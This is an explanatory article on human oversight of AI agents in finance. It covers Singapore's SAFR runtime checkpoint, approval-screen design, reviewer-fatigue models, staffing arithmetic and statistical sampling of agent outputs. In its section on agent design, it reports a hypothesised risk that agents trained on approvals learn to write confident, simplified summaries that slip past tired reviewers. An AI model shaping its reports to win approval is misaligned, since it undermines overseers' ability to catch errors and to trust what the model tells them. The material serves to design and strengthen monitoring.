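*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) is the most detailed published scheme for sorting a financial agent's actions. MAS, Singapore's central bank, published it on 3 July 2026 with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution.

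The agent first has to declare the action in a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the system then verifies the agent's identity against a register and retrieves the controls that apply, which may come from the law, the bank's policies, the product's rules or the customer's own instructions. A "disposition engine" compares the action with these controls and chooses one of four outcomes: auto-execute, observe, escalate or deny. An audit log records the result in a form that shows any later tampering.

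"Observe" means the action goes ahead with a flag for monitoring or review, and "escalate" means it waits for a person. Under SAFR, each institution writes its own controls, which it can take from the two decision rules. The invented bank's controls might look like this.

| Action | SAFR outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer reply or ordinary fee refund | Auto-execute | Reviewing every case costs more than it saves |
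| Account restriction | Observe, with a check of every case within the hour | Worth reviewing, but too urgent to hold |
| Release of a stopped payment | Escalate | Worth reviewing, and the bank recovers little afterwards |
| Release above a fixed limit | Deny | One mistake could cost too much to rely on a reviewer who catches 80% |

If the bank denies the agent permission to make a very large payment, staff can still handle it for the customer. Actions marked "observe" are in effect automatic if nobody has time to read the flags, so the bank should assign each flag to a named team with a deadline.

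Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. In one, the agent produces the record itself before each action. In the other, a gateway intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway seems safer for payments because it intercepts a request even if the agent fails to declare the action. However, the request may contain the amount and the account number but not the agent's reasons, so the reviewer has less information to judge it by.

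SAFR is a technical model and creates no duties. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate any. By October 2026, MAS had released open-source software that implements SAFR, according to Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026). In November its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a new phase that will help banks identify customers' outside agents, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*. Chia said that agents with more discretion and more impact need stronger controls, which is sensible but leaves each bank to set its own thresholds.

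### Sorting by reversibility and impact

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a simpler scheme. Its approval gate first applies rules that block dangerous actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Because the blocking rules come first, an action that matches both kinds of rule is blocked. Designers classify actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage a wrong one would do.

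These two dimensions correspond roughly to R and L. The scheme leaves out how often the agent is wrong and what a review costs, so a bank can use it to rank actions by danger but not to set the threshold for requiring approval. Two kinds of £4,000 payment look identical on this grid even if the agent is wrong about one in 50 of the first kind and one in 5,000 of the second. Each review would save £64 for the first kind and £0.64 for the second.

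Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classification itself a burden to maintain. At the invented bank, a finer split may bring little benefit. Suppose that 50 of the 200 daily releases go to payees whom the customer has paid before, and only 0.1% of these are wrong. Approval would save £3.20 on each on average, less than its £4 cost, so the bank could exempt them. It would gain £40 a day but have to maintain another rule, which a fraudster could learn to exploit.

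IMDA suggests approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. IMDA does not intend a person to approve every such action, since it also calls continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. A bank that tried would have a person approve all 20,000 replies a day, for £60,000. This example shows the problem with using irreversibility to decide how many actions to review as well as when to review them. The suggestion about unusual behaviour is more useful, because an average error rate is a poor guide to a case unlike any the bank has measured.

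The same guidance describes a scheme in use at Dayos, a company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos scored each type of request to its own IT department by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
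| 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | Nothing |

The third question, about feasibility, is a rough proxy for the cost of review. It is useful as long as a bank doesn't let the agent go ahead with an action because the bank cannot review it. Dayos made the safer choice for its most dangerous requests and kept the agent away from them.

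Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, and a bank should be wary of copying that. If the agent gives a new password to an impostor, staff can change it back in a minute, but they cannot undo what the impostor has already done. The person who requested the reset also confirms that it worked, which is no protection if that person is the impostor. The bank has to ask whether it can reverse an action's consequences, and two weeks would be far too long to wait for an audit of a password reset.

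Every scheme also needs a default for actions that match no rule and for times when no reviewer is on duty. Huang and Zhou send unmatched actions to a person, and IMDA suggests denying the action if nobody is available. Denial works for a payment, which can usually wait until morning. An urgent account restriction should take effect by default, and the system should wake someone up, because the restriction cannot wait.

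## Designing the approval step and limiting its load

Before the invented bank's agent can release a stopped payment, a person has to approve the release. Whether that person catches a wrong release depends partly on what the screen shows and how many cases they have already reviewed that day, both of which the bank controls.

### What the reviewer must see

Suppose the fraud filter stops a £4,000 payment from a customer, Mrs Hall, to her builder. The agent finds an invoice for the right amount and a message from her confirming the payment, and proposes to release the money. But the account number on the invoice is not the one she paid in March. The builder may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have got into his email and sent her an invoice with a different account number.

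| | Poor screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect** | "Execute release, case 48213" | £4,000 leaves Mrs Hall's account immediately for an account ending in 7702. She will have £310 left. |
| **Evidence** | "Customer confirmed. Invoice matched." | Her message, the invoice and the filter's reason for stopping the payment, all open on the screen |
| **What is unusual** | "Risk: low (94% confidence)" | She has never paid this account. In March she paid the same builder at an account ending in 3185. |
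| **What can be undone** | Nothing shown | The bank cannot cancel the payment after release, and recovers about 30% of the money from wrong releases. |
| **Buttons** | Approve (already selected), Reject | Release, Hold and call the customer, Reject (none selected) |

Everything on the poor screen could be accurate. But a careful reviewer could discover that the account number is new only by opening the payment history in another system, and nothing on the screen suggests a need to check it.

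The approval step should take the amount, payee and balance directly from the payment system rather than from the agent's description. That description could be wrong, as was the one the Citibank manager relied on in the Revlon case.

Singapore's framework for AI agents suggests keeping approval requests "contextual and digestible", according to Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. These two aims conflict because more context takes longer to read. An extra 30 seconds on each of 200 daily payments adds up to 100 minutes, and reviewers will soon skip a list that names ten oddities in every case. But if the list is short, reviewers may look only at what the software has picked out. The students in Skitka's experiments often missed events that their aid did not flag. The screen should also list the checks the software ran, so that a reviewer can tell whether the account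 number is unchanged or the software did not compare it. The full payment history should be one click away.

### How agent design sidelines the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that bad approval screens result from how developers build agents. Developers mostly judge an agent by its speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter. The reviewer then gets whatever the agent produces, such as its reasoning, plans and tool calls. This material is long, technical and scattered, and it arrives faster than anyone can read it. Companies tell users to double-check the results but give them little help in doing so.

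Training could make this worse. If developers count every approval as a success, including those from tired reviewers, the agent may learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but have not shown that it happens. It still complicates the recommendation in the Financial Stability Board's June draft that AI systems learn from reviewers' decisions. If a reviewer released Mrs Hall's payment, training would count the agent's action as correct, at least until she reported the fraud. A bank should train the agent only on cases whose outcome it has checked.

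Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often partway through a plan the user has to keep in mind. They accept that better explanations and logs help, but not that these will solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no screen prevents fatigue in a long session.

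Their argument is stronger for a coding agent that works for an hour than for a payment release, which is one action that depends on a few facts. A bank can fit those facts on a single screen, so better tools should help it more than they would help a programmer, although fatigue affects both kinds of review.

### Choices about how approval works

**Approving the plan or each step.** To settle Mrs Hall's case, the agent reads the file, messages her, releases the payment and writes a confirmation. A reviewer could approve the whole plan once, every step, or only the most important steps. The Singapore government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI), calls for human approval at "significant checkpoints", which here would mean the release of the payment.

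Approving a plan interrupts the reviewer less than approving each step and shows them how the steps fit together, but the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends checking the agent's authority again at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a retry. If a person approves a plan that names the account, the amount and an expiry time, software can make these checks by comparing each later step with the plan and requesting approval again if something differs, such as the account number.

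Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and present it as a batch. This works for 30 refunds caused by one failed card terminal, because a reviewer can easily spot a £250 refund among 29 of £25. Batching is unsuitable for 30 unrelated payments, because each needs its own judgement and the reviewer would be approving them all with one click.

**One approver or two.** A second approver helps only by catching what the first one missed. If each catches 80% of wrong releases and their mistakes are independent, the second catches a further 16% of all wrong releases. With 0.5% of releases wrong, the second approval saves an average of 0.08% of the amount at risk. If it costs £4, including the delay, it pays for itself on amounts above £5,000. If the second person tends to miss the same things and catches only 40% of what the first missed, the threshold rises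 to £10,000. Both of Citigroup's failures got past a second person, so £10,000 is the safer threshold to plan with.

**A required reason.** Having to write a reason can make the reviewer think about the case, but it takes time, and a reviewer can enter a stock sentence without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompts at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For a payment, a narrower question, such as which document confirms the account number, would be harder to answer without looking. The bank should require a reason for approvals as well as rejections, because if only rejections need one, approving is the easier way to clear the queue. These measures may not improve detection, since the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference to the students in Skitka's study.

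If the system approves a payment after 15 minutes without an answer from a reviewer, the number of payments released without review will be highest in the bank's busiest hours. Automatic rejection is safer, but about 199 in 200 of the payments it rejects will be genuine. It is better to keep holding the money, pass the payment to a named second reviewer after a set time, and tell the customer about the delay. The log should record an expired request as expired, because the bank would take a rejection to mean that a person had judged the case.

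**Amending the action.** If the agent proposes a £25 refund and the customer is owed £35, a reviewer who can correct the figure doesn't have to send the proposal back. But a reviewer who changes the amount or the payee has become the maker, and nobody has checked their version. A bank could let reviewers correct the wording of a letter themselves and have another person check any change to a payment's amount or destination. It should keep the agent's original proposal, because comparing it with the corrected version shows what the agent got wrong.

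Reviewers also need more options than approving or rejecting each action. Reid and colleagues want them to have authority to pause a workflow, withdraw the agent's access to a tool, or return the work to people. A reviewer who sees the same wrong overdraft charge in three letters should be able to stop a fourth letter without rejecting it by hand.

### A model of the reviewer's load

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as cases accumulate. If ℓ is the number of cases reviewed so far, including the current one, and C is the reviewer's capacity, their reliability is

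r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C at 50, the reviewer is fully reliable up to the 50th case. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each further case, to 0.80 at the 60th and the floor of 0.2 at the 90th. Turan assumes a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which he acknowledges is optimistic. At the invented bank, a fresh reviewer catches 80% of wrong releases, so here r is the fraction of that ability that remains.

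The table compares two policies for one reviewer. Under the first, the reviewer receives all 200 of the day's payments. Under the second, software ranks the payments by risk and sends the reviewer only the top 60, which are assumed to contain 80% of the errors.

| | All 200 payments | The 60 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 cases, at 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Cases with falling reliability | 40 cases, average 0.59 = 23.6 | 10 cases, average 0.89 = 8.9 |
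| Cases at the floor of 0.2 | 110 cases = 22 | None |
| Total | 95.6 | 58.9 |
| Average reliability | 95.6 ÷ 200 = 47.8% | 58.9 ÷ 60 = 98.2% |
| Share of all errors in these cases | 100% | 80% |
| **Share of a fresh reviewer's catches kept** | **47.8%** | **78.5%** |

Multiplying these shares by the fresh detection rate of 80% shows that the reviewer catches about 38% of all wrong releases under the first policy and 63% under the second. The reviewer catches more under the second policy because they check fewer payments, even though a fifth of the errors never reach them.

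Nobody has measured this curve on people. Turan chose the slope and the floor, and tried capacities of 10, 25 and 50 in a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. At a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action to the reviewer let 39% through. He says this pattern follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The formula also has no term for rest, so breaks don't help the simulated reviewer recover.

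The comparison depends on the capacity, C. If C were above about 130, one reviewer would do better with all 200 payments than with 60, because fatigue would cause fewer missed errors than leaving a fifth of the errors out of the review. Someone who needs five minutes for each case may tire after fewer cases than someone who clicks through simple prompts, but that is a guess.

The gain also depends on how well the software ranks risk. If it ranked at random, the top 60 payments would contain 30% of the errors, and the reviewer would catch only 29% of what a fresh reviewer would. Sending the top 60 alone beats sending everything only if they contain at least 49% of the errors. Huang and Zhou also call accurate classification critical. On Turan's hard cases, the risk-scoring software could catch every dangerous action only by sending practically every safe one for review too.

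Turan excludes bank fraud from his argument because, he says, where the truth eventually emerges, one can measure the person and the machine against it and use whichever predicts better. That is a sensible way to choose between them, but the truth about Mrs Hall's payment emerges after the money has gone, and knowing that it will emerge does not stop a reviewer from tiring. A bank could make better use of the later outcomes by replacing his assumed curve with a measured one. It could compare the share of wrong releases that its reviewers caught early and late in their shifts, although with one wrong release a day this would take months.

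In the same model, dual authorisation of every payment would add little detection for the extra work. Four reviewers with 50 payments each would stay fresh and catch 80% of the wrong releases. If every payment needed two reviewers, each reviewer would see 100 payments, and their average detection rate would fall to about 60%. The two reviewers of a payment would together catch 84% of wrong releases, but only if their mistakes were independent, and the reviews would take twice the staff time. It makes more sense to require a second approval only for the largest payments.

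### How many reviewers the bank needs

Approving 200 payments and checking 20 account restrictions, at 5 minutes each, takes 1,100 minutes, or 18.3 hours, every day. After breaks, meetings and messages, a full-time reviewer may have 400 minutes left, enough for 80 cases. The bank therefore needs three reviewers on duty each day, and more staff to cover nights, weekends and sickness. A single reviewer would have less than 2 minutes for each case. Turan's model doesn't account for reviewers rushing, because it counts cases and not minutes, so its 47.8% may be too optimistic for a bank that assigns every case to one person.

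Three reviewers would each see about 73 cases, well above a capacity of 50. To stay below 50, the bank would need five people, each reviewing for under four hours. They could do other work for the rest of the day, but in blocks separate from reviewing, to avoid complacency.

A daily average also hides the busy hours. Suppose 40 stopped payments arrive between five and six in the evening. Two reviewers can clear 24 in that hour and need another 40 minutes for the other 16, even if nothing new comes in. Without a rule for handling the backlog, they will probably speed up.

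Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long cases wait, how many the reviewer approves in an hour and how long they spend on each. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must protect the time available for each case by slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or bringing in more reviewers. Attackers can also exploit overload, so the bank's security staff should see the workload figures too.

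### Sending more cases or fewer

Regulators are pressing for more review where the stakes are high, as the Financial Stability Board did in its final guidance. The bank also has a financial reason to review more, because approving a payment gains it £12 on average as long as the reviewer is fresh. A risk ranking will be least reliable for a new type of fraud, which is when a person is most likely to notice something the software misses. Reviewers who see only the agent's hardest cases may also lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, partly to maintain their skills.

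The argument for sending reviewers less is based on the volume of work. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a case from the board's draft in which an agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud and a bank's analysts approve each new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year, though a fall in losses can have several causes. The draft also warns that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, too many for people to practically watch in real time.

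Habit is another reason to send reviewers fewer cases. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 65% of the code reviewers whose approval rates changed noticeably had come to approve more of what AI agents wrote. Sending only the riskiest cases also makes errors more common among the cases reviewed. About 1.3% of the bank's 60 riskiest payments are wrong, compared with 0.5% of all 200, and people find what they are looking for more reliably when it is more common.

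Much of this disagreement is about staffing. In Turan's model, the penalty depends on the number of cases per reviewer rather than the total, so a bank can solve the problem by hiring more reviewers. The table compares the cost of each option, with staff time at £36 an hour, each delayed payment at £1 and each wrong release that gets through at £4,000.

| Arrangement | Wrong releases caught | Daily loss from the rest | Daily cost of review and delay | Total |
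|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all 200 payments in 400 minutes | 38% | £2,470 | £440 | £2,910 |
| One reviewer, the 60 riskiest | 63% | £1,490 | £240 | £1,730 |
| Four reviewers, 50 payments each | 80% | £800 | £800 | £1,600 |

Sending every payment for approval is the worst policy with one reviewer and the best with four. But four reviewers who check everything do only slightly better than one who checks the 60 payments ranked riskiest. The other 140 contain one wrong release every five days, so reviewing one of them saves £4.57 on average and costs £4. If the ranking were slightly better and the top 60 held 90% of the errors, reviewing one of the rest would save only £2.29, and the bank should release them without review.

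A bank with too few reviewers should therefore reduce their load rather than let them rush. It can release the lower-ranked payments without approval, or hold them until more staff arrive if the customers can wait. If it releases them, it must still check some of them, because the reviewers who approve payments will not see the errors that the ranking missed.

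## Designing sampled review and changing its rate

The invented bank sends 20,000 replies and makes 1,000 fee refunds a day without approval, because approving each one would cost more than it saves. But somebody has to read some of the replies to check whether the agent still gets only 0.5% of them wrong. The bank has to decide how many to read, how to choose them, and what results should make it read more or fewer.

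### What a sample can and cannot do

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 of the previous day's 20,000 replies, at a cost of £600. On average, one of the 200 is wrong, and the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching it. About 99 wrong replies outside the sample stay uncorrected. Even if the bank could undo all the harm from the mistakes the reviewer catches, it would save only £32 a day on average.

Sampling does little to prevent a single large loss. If the bank reviewed a random tenth of its payment releases the next day, it would catch 8% of the wrong ones and recover 30% of the money sent in those. On an average day, it would recover £96 of the £4,000 it would otherwise lose.

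The bank's £600 buys mostly information. The bank can estimate the error rate, notice when it rises, and find faults that the agent repeats. If the agent quotes the wrong overdraft charge in 2,000 replies a day, at a cost of £80,000, about 20 of those replies will be in the sample. A reviewer who knows the right charge is very unlikely to miss them all, but one who looks it up in the same faulty table as the agent would miss every one.

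### How many cases to check

Let p be the share of actions that are wrong and s the reviewer's detection rate. A randomly chosen case leads to a catch only if it is wrong and the reviewer notices, which has probability p·s. The chance that n cases produce no catch at all is (1 − p·s)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one catch, this has to be 5%, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p·s)

For small error rates, 3/(p·s) is close enough for planning.

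| Share of actions wrong | Cases needed, perfect reviewer | Cases needed, 80% detection | Cost at 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | £222 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | £1,119 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 | £2,244 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | £11,232 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 37,446 | £112,338 |

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, gives its examiners the same formula without the s. Its *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) lists 299 cases for a 1% error rate and 59 for 5%, the same sample sizes as in the column for a perfect reviewer. An examiner who sometimes overlooks errors needs a larger sample.

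Reviewers would have to read about 37,400 replies, nearly two days of the bank's output, to find an error that affects one reply in 10,000. They would need to read about 111,000 if they caught only 27% of such errors, as players did with the rarest items in the luggage game.

The formula gives the same sample size however many actions the agent takes. A sample of 748 is about 4% of a day's replies, but collecting that many payment releases takes nearly four days even if reviewers check every one. Sampling is therefore slow to find errors among the 140 lower-ranked payments a day that a bank with too few reviewers might release without approval. If one of these payments is wrongly released every five days, reviewers would have to check all 140 each day for almost 19 days to have a 95% chance of catching one. The bank will usually learn more about these payments from customers' fraud reports.

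### When the reviewer finds nothing

A clean sample puts an upper limit on the error rate. Solving the formula for p gives

highest plausible p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

Suppose a reviewer who detects 80% of errors checks 200 replies a day. After a day when the reviewer finds no errors, the bank can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.9% of that day's replies were wrong, but that could still mean about 370 wrong replies. When 0.5% of replies are wrong, the reviewer will find no errors on 45% of days.

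When a small sample contains only a few errors, the error rate among all the items can also be much higher than the sample suggests. In an example from the OCC's booklet, examiners want to know whether a bank's error rate is below 10%, and they find two errors in 29 loans. That is 7% of the sample, but with 95% confidence the rate among all the loans could be as high as 20%. The booklet tells examiners to choose the acceptable error rate before they draw the sample and not to change it afterwards, so that they can't pick a limit to fit the results.

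False alarms inflate the error count. If a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of correct replies, a daily sample of 200 will produce about four false alarms and less than one real catch, so someone has to confirm each flagged case before the bank counts it as an error. The confirmed rate is then too low, because it leaves out the errors the reviewer missed. For this reason, *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for inspecting customer-service agents, treats its rate of confirmed bad cases as a lower bound. A bank that knows the share of errors its reviewers catch can get a better estimate by dividing the confirmed rate by that share. If the confirmed rate is 0.4% and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the best estimate is 0.5%.

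Counting different kinds of error separately also helps. When the OCC's examiners check 230 mortgages against three consumer laws, they work out a separate limit for each law, because a combined figure would not support any useful conclusion. If the invented bank counted clumsy sentences and wrong charges together, the total could fall while the number of wrong charges rose.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

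In a simple random sample, every reply has the same chance of being picked. In a stratified sample, the bank divides the replies into groups and then picks at random within each group. A risk-targeted sample concentrates on the replies that seem most likely to be wrong or most harmful.

Suppose 2,000 of the day's replies concern charges or eligibility, and 40 of these (2%) are wrong. The other 18,000 contain the remaining 60 wrong replies. The table compares three ways to choose 200 replies for review.

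| Method | Replies on charges or eligibility | Other replies | Wrong replies caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (on average) | 20 | 180 | 0.8 |
| Stratified, half from each group | 100 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Fully targeted | 200 | 0 | 3.2 |

The OCC uses stratification mainly to ensure that small groups appear in the sample. In one of its examples, examiners take 18, 8 and 5 loans from three channels with 12,000, 5,000 and 3,000 loans. This keeps the groups in proportion, so on average it doesn't catch more errors than a random sample. A bank that takes half its sample from the riskier tenth of replies catches more than twice as many, but the error rate in that sample no longer directly estimates the overall rate.

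The bank can estimate the overall error rate by weighting the errors that reviewers find. Over ten days, reviewers read 1,000 replies from each group and confirm 16 errors among the riskier replies, those on charges and eligibility, and three among the rest. Dividing 19 by 2,000 gives 0.95%, almost double the true rate, because the reviewers read one in 20 of the riskier replies but only one in 180 of the others. Each error they find therefore represents 20 errors in the first group and 180 in the second.

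(16 × 20) + (3 × 180) = 860 errors in 200,000 replies = 0.43%

Dividing by the detection rate of 80% gives 0.54%, close to the true 0.5%. In general, with N_h replies in group h, of which reviewers read n_h and confirm x_h errors,

estimated p = (1/s) × Σ (N_h/N) × (x_h/n_h)

where N is the total number of replies. The estimate is only slightly less precise than one from a random sample of the same size. More than half of it still depends on three errors, so the bank shouldn't make much of a change from one fortnight to the next.

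Weighting works only if the bank knows each case's chance of selection and that chance is above zero. When OCC examiners choose loans by judgement, they may report that five of the 24 loans they reviewed were wrong, but they must not use that result to estimate an error rate for the whole portfolio. The fully targeted sample in the table has a similar problem, because reviewers would have no way to notice if wrong answers among the other 18,000 replies doubled from 60 to 120 a day.

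Part of the sample has to stay random, however good the targeting is. People, or the software they use, choose the risky groups from faults they already know about, and a new fault may appear somewhere else. A random part also lets the bank test the targeting. If the "low-risk" replies contain errors as often as the "high-risk" ones, the targeting finds no more errors than random selection would.

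An unexpected cluster of errors in one group is a reason to draw a new sample from that group before judging it. For example, if OCC examiners find two errors in a sample, both among the five loans from the smallest channel, they may draw a new sample from that channel alone, because five loans are too few to judge it by.

### How long a fault runs before someone catches it

If reviewers read a share f of the replies and detect a share s of the faulty ones they read, they catch each faulty reply with probability f·s. On average, the agent has sent 1/(f·s) faulty replies by the time a reviewer catches one. At a sampling rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, that is 125 replies, which cost the bank £5,000.

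This number is the same for common and rare faults, but rare faults run for longer. A fault that affects 20 replies a day will run for about six days, and one that affects two a day will run for two months.

The bank can use this to choose a sampling rate. Suppose a new fault appears every ten days on average and continues until a reviewer catches it. Reading a share f of the replies costs £60,000·f a day. The faults cost 0.1 × £40/(0.8·f), or £5/f, a day. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, at f² = 5/60,000, which gives a rate of 0.9%, or 183 replies a day, so 200 is about right. If faults appeared four times as often, the best rate would only double. If customers complained about faults quickly, the bank could sample less.

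When a fault is common, the delay before review matters more than the sampling rate. A reviewer who reads replies the next day starts after the agent has sent the wrong overdraft charge to 2,000 people. A reviewer needs to read only 36 replies to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one reply in ten. If the bank's replies are spread over an eight-hour day and the reviewer reads 25 an hour as they go out, reading 36 takes less than an hour and a half. By then, about 360 customers would have received the wrong charge, at a cost of £14,400 instead of £80,000, for the same reviewing time.

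### Sampling rates in practice

American bank examiners publish unusually precise rules for checking mortgage data. Lenders must keep a register of mortgage applications, with details such as the loan amount and whether they approved the application. Examiners compare a random sample of entries with the loan files, in up to two stages. The FFIEC, the council of American bank supervisors, sets the sample sizes (FFIEC, 2017).

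| Entries in the register | Entries checked first | Errors in one field that lead to a second stage | Total checked after the second stage | Errors in one field that require correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191–500 | 30 | 2 | 59 | 3 |
| 501–100,000 | 35 | 2 | 79 | 4 |
| More than 100,000 | 61 | 2 | 159 | 4 |

For a register of 500,000 entries, even the full sample is 0.03%. The examiners can use such a small sample because they are looking for fields with many errors. If 1% of the entries in a field are wrong, there is an 88% chance that the examiners find fewer than two errors among the first 61 and stop checking that field. At 5%, the chance falls to 18%. This method would be a poor way to detect a rise in an agent's error rate from 0.5% to 1%.

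AI companies review a much smaller share of their own agents' work than the invented bank's 1%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's voluntary reporting that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review, at most a hundredth of the bank's rate. At Anthropic, software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, which implies that people review 0.0001% or less of all agent activity. Reviewers at both companies see only cases that software has picked out, so their findings can't be used to estimate how often the agents go wrong.

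The percentage of cases reviewed is useful for comparing how many people a rare fault will reach before someone catches it. It is a poor guide to how well an organisation knows its error rate, which depends on how many cases its staff check and how they choose them.

### Searching past cases

When a reviewer catches a wrong overdraft charge in a letter, correcting that letter helps only one customer. By contrast, once the errors in a field reach the FFIEC threshold, bank examiners require the lender to correct that field throughout its register and resubmit the register. Examiners can also order this below the threshold if the errors would make the data unreliable, for example because the lender has recorded withdrawn applications as refusals.

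The OCC likewise tells its examiners to look for the cause of each error and to ask whether seemingly isolated errors share a cause. If errors may have harmed customers, examiners should consider whether the bank needs to review earlier cases. The bank is responsible for working out how far the problem extends.

Staff at the invented bank would first have to find out why the agent quoted the wrong charge, since the cause determines which cases to search. If somebody entered the wrong figure in the agent's instructions on Monday, the search begins on Monday. To find that date, the bank needs a dated record of every change to the model, the instructions and the fee tables. It should not start the search at the last clean sample, because the fault may already have been present then. When a fault affects 20 replies a day, a reviewer who reads 200 replies a day will miss it on 85% of days.

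Software can then search every reply since Monday for the wrong figure. Suppose it finds the figure in 9,500 of 100,000 replies. Other replies may contain the same mistake in different words, such as "the charge is the same as last year". If a reviewer reads 373 of the remaining 90,500 replies and finds no mistakes, up to about 900 of the 90,500 (1%) could still be wrong. Narrowing the search by topic would be better. If 10,000 customers asked about overdrafts, only 500 of them received a reply without the wrong figure, and reading all 500 replies costs £1,500.

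The bank then has to write to the affected customers and compensate those who lost money. After it corrects the instructions, it should take a new sample of overdraft replies, because the correction may have failed or caused a different mistake.

### Dodge's rule for changing the rate

So far the sampling rate has been constant. In 1943 the American statistician Harold Dodge proposed a plan that raises and lowers it according to the results. He designed it for goods that come off a production belt one at a time, as *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains. It has two steps:

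1. Check every case until i in a row are right.
2. Then check only a random fraction f. At the first wrong case, return to step 1.

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the formulas for how much checking this requires, assuming that each case has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, and that inspectors never miss an error. In these formulas, q is 1 − p.

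Let u(k) be the average number of cases an inspector checks to get k right in a row. They first need k − 1 in a row and then check one more. With probability p that case is wrong and they have to start again, so

u(k) = u(k − 1) + 1 + p·u(k), which gives u(k) = [u(k − 1) + 1] / q

Starting from u(0) = 0 and repeating this i times gives the average length of step 1:

u = (1 − qⁱ) / (p·qⁱ)

In step 2, each passing case ends the sampling with probability f·p, because the inspector has to select it and it has to be wrong. The step therefore lasts v = 1/(f·p) cases on average, of which the inspector checks 1/p. The share of all cases that the inspector checks in the long run is

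F = (u + f·v) / (u + v) = f / [f + (1 − f)·qⁱ]

The table uses i = 100 and f = 10%.

| | 1% of cases wrong | 5% of cases wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 100 in a row are right (q¹⁰⁰) | 36.6% | 0.59% |
| Average length of full checking (u) | 173 cases | 3,358 cases |
| Average length of sampling (v) | 1,000 cases | 200 cases |
| Cases checked during sampling (f·v) | 100 | 20 |
| **Share of all cases checked (F)** | 273/1,173 = **23%** | 3,378/3,558 = **95%** |

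The amount of checking rises steeply with the error rate, but inspectors can apply the rule without knowing that rate. If they correct every error they find, 0.77% of cases are still wrong when the error rate is 1%, but only 0.25% when it is 5%. The share of cases left wrong is highest, at 1.1%, when the error rate is about 2.1%. Under Dodge's assumptions, the long-run average can't exceed 1.1%.

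For payments, this limit is meaningful only if a person checks the sampled cases before the money leaves. The bank would therefore hold a random tenth of the releases for review instead of checking them the next day.

### Adapting the rule to an AI agent

Reviewers miss some errors. If their detection rate, s, is 80%, they see errors at a rate of p·s rather than p, so they are more likely to complete a run of 100 cases without finding one. The share of cases they check then falls from 23% to 20% when 1% of cases are wrong, and from 95% to 87% when 5% are wrong. They also miss a fifth of the errors in the cases they check. As a result, when 5% of cases are wrong, 1.5% of all cases remain wrong after review, about six times as many as with perfect checking. The share that remains wrong also no longer has a ceiling. If 10% of the agent's cases are wrong, at least 2% will get through even when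 reviewers check everything.

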